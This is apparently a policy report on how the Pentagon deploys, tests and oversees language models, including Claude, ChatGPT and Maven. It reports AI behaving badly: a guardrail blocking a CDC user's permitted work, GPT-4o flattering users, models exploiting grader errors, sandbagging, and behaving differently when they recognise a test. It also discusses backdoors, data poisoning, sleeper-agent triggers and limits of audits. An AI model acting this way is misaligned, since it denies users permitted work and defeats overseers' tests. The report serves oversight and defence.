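Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. The government's record did not describe, even in outline, how the company could disable Claude or change it during an operation. The Pentagon had been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, but the government did not claim to have found any.

The word "undisputedly" has a specific legal meaning here because Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which allows a court to rule without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Ramasamy gave a detailed account, and the government offered no evidence against it. Its lawyers did not contend that Michael's memorandum put the point in dispute. Lin therefore accepted, without an inspection of the servers, that Anthropic had no access.

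### From live interference to a "poisoned" version

By the time of the ruling, the government had changed its argument. Michael's declaration of 17 March warned of interference during an operation, but his next one, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department of War's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update, a new model with some undisclosed restriction or fault trained into it.

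The lawyers argued over this at a hearing on 30 July. Parloff's live notes, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), paraphrase the speakers. According to the notes, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said that an armourer can take a rifle apart and check it against the specification, but nobody can inspect a frontier model that way. He added that the Pentagon wants the latest models, and that each new one gives the company another chance to slip in a guardrail. Lin asked how this differed from buying drones, since any shipment might contain software that makes them destroy themselves. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than traditional software or hardware.

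Harlow also cited the CDC's experience as an example of what the Pentagon feared. A guardrail had stopped the agency from doing something it was permitted to do. Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model. The example shows that a developer's restrictions can obstruct a legitimate user, which is a risk for a military customer. But it is weak evidence of sabotage, because Anthropic helped solve the problem and the CDC apparently never suggested that the company had caused it on purpose.

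Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that the government raised the risk of new versions only after the company showed that it had no control over deployed ones. He said that every frontier model is opaque, and that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and then done the damage quietly. Lin agreed that the change of argument suggested a pretext. She also noted that many suppliers of defence software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. She concluded that a fault in some future version was no reason to skip a fair hearing in March. However, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington found the fear about future versions reasonable when it upheld the second designation in September.

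The government may have taken up the poisoned-version theory as a pretext because its first theory had failed, but the theory could still be correct about where a developer's influence lies. A company needs a connection to a running model to interfere with it, whereas a poisoned version needs no connection because the military's own staff install it. Cutting the network off from the internet therefore prevents interference with a running model but does almost nothing to stop a poisoned version.

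The two also differ in what the developer can know. A company with live access could learn of a particular strike in advance and shut the model off that night. A company that can act only through training would have to decide months earlier how the model should behave in a class of situations, without knowing who would use it or where. It might train the model to give vague answers when a prompt appears to concern an autonomous weapon. This is less precise than shutting the model off, but it could affect every office that installs the version, and users might mistake the vagueness for an ordinary weakness of the model.

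The lawsuit was about a company that might betray its customer, but a loyal developer could also cause harm by unknowingly training a misaligned model. The misalignment would already be in the weights when the military installed it. This adds a sixth question to the five: who trains the next version, and who decides to install it? Anthropic trained new versions of Claude Gov, and the Pentagon decided whether to install them. That control protects the Pentagon only from faults its tests can find, and hidden behaviour may not appear during testing.

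### How far the court record can be trusted

The government had good reason to contradict Ramasamy if it could. It was defending a decision by the secretary, and the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems on which Anthropic supposedly had a backdoor. If someone had found a connection to Anthropic's offices, the government's lawyers would very probably have mentioned it. That they didn't is better evidence for Ramasamy's account than the declaration alone, which came from an executive at Anthropic, a company that expected to lose billions of dollars because of the dispute.

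Lin's reasoning did not cite any independent engineer's inspection of the deployment, and the court decided the matter on the written record. In the Washington case, Michael submitted a further declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models both before and after delivery. Anthropic's brief describes this declaration in order to attack it, so its account is partisan. One of Michael's points apparently concerned Anthropic engineers with security clearances who might work on a deployed model. The company replied that only the Pentagon could give them access and that they would work under Pentagon supervision.

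That reply is reasonable, but it qualifies the claim that Anthropic has no access. An engineer inside a secure building can influence a model by adjusting its instructions, without any remote connection. The Pentagon can refuse to let such people in or watch what they do, but either requires an official who understands the work. A reader assessing another deployment should therefore ask for a list of the vendor's staff with accounts on the network, as well as a diagram of the network's connections.

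A company may also learn how the military uses its model without seeing any prompts. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The government's lawyer said the details were unsuitable for a public hearing. It is unclear whether the executive was asking about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the job, or how the executive knew about the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and nobody has identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

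Lin's findings concern one developer and how it supplied one customer, so they do not apply to Google, xAI or OpenAI. They also do not establish what Amazon's administrators could do to the servers, or what Palantir's engineers could do to the surrounding software. For example, a change to Palantir's instructions could have altered the analyst's summaries without making any statement in Ramasamy's declaration false.

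### OpenAI's classified deployment

By its own account, OpenAI chose a different design. It published a description of its agreement for classified work on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard drones). It would run its own safety software, including classifiers it could update, to check that the military was respecting the agreed limits. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also remain involved, some helping the government use the models and others working on safety.

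By that description, OpenAI keeps several of the powers that Anthropic swore it lacked. It can change the filters after deployment. Its classifiers have to process prompts or answers to judge them, although that does not mean an employee reads them. If a classifier can block requests as well as flag them, OpenAI can also withhold the service for particular tasks without shutting down the whole system. The company's public account does not make clear how much its staff can see or what happens when a classifier flags a request.

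The contract might settle these points, but the rules for the safety software are probably in the oversight section, which the government redacted. Lin's order records that Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI had just won the business that Amodei's company was losing, so his opinion is not independent. If he was right, OpenAI's safeguards give less protection than it claims, and it has less influence over military work than its description implies.

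The Pentagon thus excluded one company partly for a power over deployed models that it turned out not to have, while accepting a design in which OpenAI says it keeps some of that power. OpenAI had agreed to terms that the Pentagon liked, and officials may care more about which company has this power than about whether any company has it. The technical arrangement is still a better guide to a company's influence than the company's attitude, because attitudes can change faster than software.

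Each design also has a safety drawback. Company-run classifiers might catch a model behaving strangely across many offices, because one team can look for patterns in the alarms, but they also give that team a means of interfering. A static copy protects the military from live interference by the developer, but it also prevents the people who know the model best from watching it. If Claude Gov had developed an odd habit when summarising intelligence, Anthropic could not have noticed unless someone at the Pentagon reported it.

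### The cloud host's engineers

The company that runs the servers needs people to maintain them. In July 2025, Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for about a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data (impact levels 4 and 5). The Pentagon did not allow foreigners to handle such data directly, so Microsoft used workers in the United States with security clearances, called "digital escorts", as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

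When something needed repair, an engineer in China worked out what to do and sent the commands to an escort, who entered them in the Pentagon's system. Having the escort enter the commands met the security rule, even though the Pentagon regards China as its main rival. The escort was supposed to spot anything harmful, but many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that they had to trust the work because they could not really tell whether it was malicious.

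Microsoft said that it had followed the government's requirements and that its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. ProPublica did not identify any act of sabotage, but it reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon earlier that year described escorted access without disclosing that some of the engineers were in China. An official who signs an authorization to operate relies on such plans, and if a plan omits where the administrators work, the official accepts a risk without knowing how large it is.

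The reports concerned ordinary cloud maintenance and did not involve a language model, but a model on a cloud server depends on the same kind of administrators. One of them could use a short script to switch off the server, copy the record of prompts or disable a filter. Secretly replacing the model's weights would be harder because the files are very large and any change would almost certainly alter their checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. This check helps only if someone outside the host's team keeps the original checksum and compares it with the current one.

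Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud services, and Hegseth ordered a review of the department's other cloud contracts. In August he announced that the escort programme using Chinese engineers was over. He sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit of the programme, including the code that the engineers in China had submitted. He also opened a separate Pentagon investigation.

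In September 2025 the Pentagon changed its security rules to bar cloud companies from using staff from adversary countries on its systems. When the companies use other foreign staff, the escorts must have the technical knowledge to follow the work, and the company must keep detailed logs of who did what. Congress also banned access from China and other adversary countries in the annual defence law that Trump signed that December. Microsoft and the other hosts still have administrator access because they need it to repair the servers, and the Pentagon still depends on the escorts and the logs to catch a harmful command.

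## Test a new version before it replaces the old one

A customer that can refuse a new version of a model still needs a way to judge it.

### Why a new model is not a patch

Engineers who patch a program may alter a few dozen lines of code, so they can work out which features those lines affect and test those features hardest. They cannot do this with version replacement, the installation of a newly trained model in place of the old one. A new model may have billions of weights, nearly all different from the old ones, and engineers cannot tell from the differences how its behaviour will change. They have to assume that any behaviour may have changed, including behaviour that nobody meant to change.

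*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from 84 per cent to 51 per cent. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, got much better at the same task over the same period. GPT-4 declined partly because the June version responded less well to an instruction to reason step by step. An organisation whose prompts relied on that instruction would have received worse answers without changing anything.

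OpenAI missed a change of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports good results from both its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. A summariser with the same fault might present the evidence as supporting whichever plan an officer already prefers.

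Replacing a model also affects everything people have built on it. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay by a director at Google's public-sector business, reports that staff have created 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil. A new version could change how all of them behave on the same day. Testing each one for ten minutes would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

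### Changes around the model

Developers usually announce a new model, but changes to the surrounding software attract less notice. An integrator's engineer can rewrite a standing instruction in a few minutes, and may do so many times between model versions. If only a new version number triggers testing, nobody will test these changes.

Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as new weights. On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on the social network X published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said the cause was not the underlying language model but an update to code that fed material to the bot. The update had been live for 16 hours. If that is right, an inspector who compared the weights before and after the update would have found them identical. The public bot was not the government's version of Grok, but the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial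 Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its agreement with xAI only six days later.

The military's version of ChatGPT was also due to change after its launch on GenAI.mil. In a release that Vincent quotes, the Pentagon promised "additional features sequenced over time". A record of what the military is using at any given time should therefore include the standing instructions, filters, data connections and tools as well as the model's name, with the date of each change and the name of whoever approved it.

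Some contracts may soon require vendors to disclose controls they have added to a model. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to carry out White House rules against political bias in AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that, under those rules, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to reveal added controls such as "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". That list would help testers even though the rules are aimed at political bias. The White House encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems but does not require it, so disclosure may remain optional on the networks where a changed instruction could do the most harm.

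### The checks in order

Testers should first check whether the weights on the military's server are the ones the developer meant to send. The developer signs the file with a secret digital key, and the customer verifies the signature and the checksum to detect tampering in transit.

Checking the signature on an update would not have detected the compromise of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program helped thousands of organisations monitor their networks. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that assembled Orion and added their own code before SolarWinds signed the finished product, so the signature was valid. The company released the infected updates between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation that December while investigating a breach of its own network.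 The White House later said the hackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Training plays the same role for a model as the system that assembled Orion did for that software. A valid signature shows who sent the weights, but not whether the training data were clean or whether anybody interfered with the training. To find out, a customer has to ask where the data came from, who could alter them and whether the developer kept records.

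The security review comes next. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) cites a former defence official who called the process "arduous" and described two agencies working on it together. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment where the model will run. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Much of this work concerns the environment, so a second version can probably reuse it and arrive faster. But the weights are new each time, so a quick security review of a replacement is reasonable only if somebody also repeats the behavioural tests.

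Behavioural tests come next. For the headquarters summariser, testers could assemble sets of forty old reports, with one report in each set that an experienced analyst considers essential, and check whether each version's summary includes it. They should compare results on individual tasks as well as the average. Suppose the old version handles 450 of 500 tasks correctly and the new one handles 460. The new version may fail 30 tasks that the old one handled correctly, offset by 40 new successes. If those 30 all involve reports that a site is empty, the officer would be safer with the old version.

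User preference is a poor substitute for this comparison. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster". Both may be true, but people also liked the flattering GPT-4o in its trial. Users notice speed and style at once, but someone who reads only a summary can't see that it left out a report. The Pentagon may have compared accuracy too, but it has published no results.

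After the tests, a few offices get the new version while the rest keep the old one. CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped this step on 19 July 2024 when it sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers all at once. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, put the direct loss to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one per cent of customers first, withdrawing it after 78 minutes would have spared most of the rest.

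A faulty model probably wouldn't crash. The first offices to use it therefore need someone to compare its answers with the source documents, or the limited release will only show that the software runs. In a survey described by KJZZ, auditors found that six of ten project teams had identified risks in using their AI systems operationally, so those teams at least knew what to look for during a limited release.

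Version pinning keeps the rest of the organisation on the old model during testing. A static deployment is already pinned because its model doesn't change automatically. On a hosted service, pinning works only as long as the vendor keeps running the old version. Anthropic, for example, promises commercial customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which gives them time to test the successor.

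Pinning the model does not pin the software around it. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem. They could keep the main program one or two versions behind the latest, but that setting did not apply to the frequent small updates that CrowdStrike released separately. A file in one of those updates caused the crash, so the computers of customers who had pinned the program crashed too. CrowdStrike later began releasing those files in stages and gave customers more control over them.

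The last safeguard is rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version when the new one goes wrong. This requires a saved copy of the old weights. The old prompts and filters must be saved too, because instructions adjusted for the new model may not suit the old one. Someone must also have the authority to order a rollback without waiting for the vendor. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that the October templates give a contractor 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, which is reasonable for a contract dispute but far too long to wait when a summariser is faulty in a war.

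Law or policy can also rule out a rollback that would be technically easy. After the Pentagon moved an office from Claude to another company's model, its own designation of Anthropic was an obstacle to switching back. Rollback also doesn't undo any decisions officers have already made using the bad summaries, and someone would have to trace those decisions.

### Thirty days from public release

This testing takes time, and Pentagon policy is to deploy new models more quickly. The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 directs CDAO to agree on a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). It also makes vendors' ability to meet that schedule "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

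Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) summarizes this as a directive to make the latest models available within 30 days. The actual wording is a little weaker. It requires an arrangement that would let the Pentagon deploy a model that fast, so an official who spent 60 days testing one would not clearly be disobeying it. Other parts of the memo weigh against such a delay. It says that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", which is hard to reconcile with pinning. It lists authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

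The memo also tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". It does not define "alignment", which may mean agreement between offices, as it often does in management writing, or whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Either way, a tester who asks for another month has to argue against the secretary's stated preference.

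There is a serious case for replacing the old version quickly, because it has faults too, and an officer who waits for a better summariser keeps using a worse one. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. A deadline can also force officials to cut paperwork instead of tests. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Pentagon trial in which AI agents automate parts of the authorization process, including documents that people now type by hand. If that works, testers could gain weeks without any change to the deadline.

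Reported delivery times vary enormously:

- Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International.
- Some newer AI companies said in May 2026 that the military had cut the process of bringing them onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to under three, as The Indian Express reported.
- ChatGPT took nearly seven months to reach GenAI.mil after the announcement in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), although an OpenAI official had expected early July.
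- Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026, according to CNAS.

The companies say that onboarding has been cut from 18 months to under three, but the Pentagon has not published dates that would allow anyone to check this. The claim also covers only a company's first arrival on a network, not how long officials spend on a new version from a company already there. Nor is it clear whether officials saved the 15 months by removing queues, paperwork or tests. ChatGPT took seven months to reach an unclassified site, which suggests that fast onboarding is not yet universal. The site opened with 5.4 Terra when OpenAI's latest model was 5.6 Terra, a person familiar with the company's work told Vincent.

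A same-day release meets the 30-day goal, but a military customer that installs the model on the first day can rely only on tests done before release. Ordinary users find many faults in the first days after a model appears, as they did with GPT-4o, and a customer that waits even a week can learn about those faults before installing it. The CNAS essay does not describe the tests done on Gemini 3.5 Flash before its release. Its author, who works for Google, expects simultaneous release to become normal and recommends monthly model upgrades.

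The Pentagon's small responsible-AI office is unlikely to grow soon. Officials told the auditors that they did not expect to fill its vacancies during a restructuring, according to Military Times. Some senators want to add outside pressure through an October bill that would create new reporting requirements for frontier models in military use, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill's guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary.

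### What 10,000 successful tests prove

Suppose testers have time for 10,000 prompts and the new version fails none of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the model fails at a rate *p*, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 10,000 is (1 − *p*)^10,000. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

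(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03 per cent.

If the failure rate were higher than that, a perfect score would have been less than 5 per cent likely. After *n* tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

A failure rate of 0.03 per cent could still mean thousands of failures a day across the Pentagon's workforce, which Michael put at three and a half million people, according to DefenseScoop (2026). If each person sent just under four prompts a day, the total would be about 13 million prompts, and 0.03 per cent of those is about 3,900 failures. That is the highest number consistent with the test result at this level of confidence, and the real number could be far lower or zero.

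Actual use has been much lighter. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts by late May, or roughly 350,000 a day since the launch. At that volume, the same bound allows about 100 failures a day. Most would be harmless, such as a mistake in a travel form that the traveller corrects. But use could plausibly reach 13 million prompts a day in the future, especially if agents begin to send their own prompts. To bring the bound below one failure a day at that volume, testers would need about 39 million successful tests.

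The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones. If testers write short, tidy questions and officers paste in forty badly formatted reports, the bound does not apply to the officers' use of the model. And 10,000 tests are not independent if they consist of 100 questions reworded 100 times each.

Hidden behaviour breaks this assumption completely. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains some trigger, such as a reference to a particular place. Let *q* be the share of real prompts that contain the trigger, *f* the failure rate with it and *g* the failure rate without it. The overall rate is then

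*qf* + (1 − *q*)*g*.

If none of the 10,000 tests contains the trigger, they set a limit on *g* but provide no information about *f*, which could be 100 per cent. Ten million more tests without the trigger would not help. Drawing the tests at random from real prompts is better, but a rare trigger will usually be missing from the sample. If one real prompt in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has about a one per cent chance of including it, while a system receiving 13 million prompts a day would encounter it about 13 times a day.

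Ordinary software has the same problem. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis (2024) explains that its program supplied 20 values to a component that could read 21. The company's tests and several earlier files, which it had sent to customers without trouble, never made the program read the 21st value, but the file of 19 July did. Engineers could then find the mismatch by reading the code, which nobody can yet do reliably with a model's weights.

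### What experiments have found about hidden behaviour

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) studied how little corrupted training data it takes to produce such behaviour. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with a small number of poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish when it met a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Using 100 documents did not work reliably.

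The result undermines, for models of up to 13 billion weights, the previously common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical for large models. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would affect one. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that any user would notice, so the study does not show how much data it would take to make a model omit certain reports convincingly. It does suggest that someone inspecting a random sample of the training data would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents.

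Later training does not necessarily remove hidden behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to show hidden behaviour in response to a trigger, then applied standard safety training methods. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. One method, which trains a model on prompts that bring out its bad behaviour, made some models better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts, so they looked safer in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

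Auditors can sometimes find a fault of this kind if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated grader that scores answers during training. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this aim, to investigate. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

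Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the teams knew there was something to find in the exercise. Even so, the difference in access matters for the Pentagon, because a customer who buys a proprietary model through a cloud service normally has the same access as the fourth team. Open weights give the customer more access, but developers that publish weights often keep the training data private, and the successful teams could examine both.

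Automated auditors could examine more versions in less time. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues had an AI agent audit the same model. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Such an agent could be a useful extra check on a replacement that has to be ready in 30 days, but if it found no problems, that would be weak evidence of safety.

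The evidence since then is mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it when asked. An investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts, which is encouraging for customers without access to the weights. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent, and its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. A method that works on behaviour from one kind of training may therefore fail on another, and a customer does not know which kind to expect.

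*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that examines a model's weights and tries to reconstruct any trigger without knowing in advance what it is. The scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It cannot examine a model that the customer can reach only through prompts. It performs best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it would help more against the gibberish in the poisoning study than against a summariser that omits a different report each time.

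Underperformance is particularly hard to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It used five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. A team of auditors could not reliably tell those models from the others. Further training on a correct example of the task restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the other models, so improvement alone did not show that a model had been underperforming.

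### When a model recognises the test

A test may also fail because the model treats it as a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) examined whether frontier models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 conversations and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People reached 92 per cent. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on plain chats.

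Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and Anthropic's 2025 experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it sometimes does. The researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that they associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The method is imprecise and may have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning. Still, the model may have done well in the original tests partly because it treated them as tests.

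By early 2026, models' recognition of tests had begun to limit what outside auditors could conclude. In January, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined two preliminary versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence either way, and it would have needed substantial further experiments to reach a conclusion. Anthropic released the model in early February.

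This means the absence of any sign of a test could itself trigger hidden behaviour, and no ordinary test can reproduce that condition. The best available response is to make the test look exactly like real work. The military could replay real prompts from a classified network through the new version, on the same network and with the same instructions, and have analysts compare its answers with the old version's before anyone relies on them. This suits a summariser, which only returns text. Testing an agent that sends messages or assigns tasks would require convincing copies of the systems it acts on, and the agent might detect the difference. Prompts recorded in peacetime also cannot reproduce those of a major war, when a fault could do the most damage.

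## Follow the model's output to a military decision

A fault that survives testing does harm only when the model's output changes something outside the model. On a military network this can happen in four ways: an officer reads a summary, a targeting system recommends a strike or a plan, an engineer installs code that the model wrote, or an agent acts through its tools. In each case someone has the last chance to stop the output before it takes effect, and how much protection that person provides depends on what they can verify with the information and time they have.

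| Path | Last human check | What that person can verify | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summary | The officer who acts on it | Whether its statements match the reports she opens | A report that the summary leaves out |
| Target or plan recommendation | The officer with authority to approve it | Whether the evidence on her screen supports it | Wrong data behind the screen, and options that never appeared |
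| Code for military software | The engineer who approves the change | Whether the code passes its tests and reads sensibly | A fault that appears only in rare cases |
| Agent acting through tools | Whoever approves the action or, if the agent acts alone, whoever gave it access | The proposed action, or only the agent's permissions | What an unsupervised agent does with those permissions |

### Intelligence summaries

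The officer at headquarters can check what her summary contains much more easily than what it omits. If it says that trucks left a site on Tuesday and links to the report, she can open the report and compare. To find out whether the summary left out an important report, she has to read all forty, which would take three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. If she has time for only four, chosen at random, she has a one in ten chance of opening it.

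An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes the triage trap, in which a system that sorts information determines which alternatives a commander sees, and some "options never appear at all". This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, because even a sceptical officer can doubt only what she is shown. The essay attributes the trap more to institutions than to software, since a command that rewards speed will let the system narrow the choice. If so, a standing order might help more than a better model. For example, a commander could have someone read a sample of the omitted reports every day and count the serious omissions.

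### How Maven turns data into a target

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for combining intelligence, choosing targets and ordering strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

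Maven puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The data can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

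Maven's older AI models search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst looks at the same picture and confirms or rejects the label. In tests that became public in 2024, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that helped to develop Maven. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

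After a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, using factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this process used to involve eight or nine systems.

Language models appear to have added two main abilities to Maven, according to CSIS. Users can question the system in ordinary language, and a model can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from the image models. CSIS gives no measurements to support either number.

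These newer outputs are harder to check than a yellow box. If the model reports that the enemy moves missiles to a certain depot on Thursday nights, an analyst has to review weeks of detections to confirm it. If the output is a claim about what the enemy intends, the analyst may have no picture to compare it with.

A human officer reviews Maven's recommendations and either authorises the attack or forwards the file for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity. Because the officer selects the target, Directive 3000.09 would not require senior review of the software. However, all the evidence on the officer's screen may have come through Maven, in which case rereading it is not an independent check. An independent check would need a source outside the system or an analyst who has examined the original data.

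### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

Emil Michael said in September 2026 that Palantir's work had moved away from Anthropic, which in effect confirmed that Maven had used Claude. Claude's role in particular operations is much less certain.

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January 2026. The Brennan Center writes that the military "reportedly" used Claude in the operation, and CSIS refers to reports that it did so through an unspecified Palantir system. Michael's account of an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation offers some support for these reports, but the details are not public. Claude may have helped plan the raid or only summarised documents for a briefing.

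The evidence for Maven's role in the war with Iran is stronger than the evidence for Claude's. CSIS states as fact that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports for Maven's importance in the war. According to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so outsiders have inferred its role partly from the pace of the strikes.

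The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian that Claude was part of Maven during the war. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Claude's role was to let users interact with Maven in natural language, and Vision of Humanity says it put intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of targeting. The Brennan Center describes reports that AI recommended hundreds of targets, ranked them and evaluated whether an attack would be legal. It is unclear which of these tasks, if any, Claude performed.

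Even rewording reports could affect a strike. An officer who reads a plain-language version needs it to preserve warnings such as "one source, unconfirmed".

An AI-assisted strike can go wrong without the language model being at fault. After a strike on an Iranian school, much of the coverage was about whether Claude had made something up. In a Guardian passage that TechYes reproduces, the historian Kevin Baker argued that people had failed to update a database and that a fast targeting system made the failure deadly. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a website listed it as a school and satellite images showed playgrounds. Baker's account is not an official finding. If he is right, whoever approved the strike could have found the error, but only by looking beyond the database entry.

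### A thousand decisions an hour

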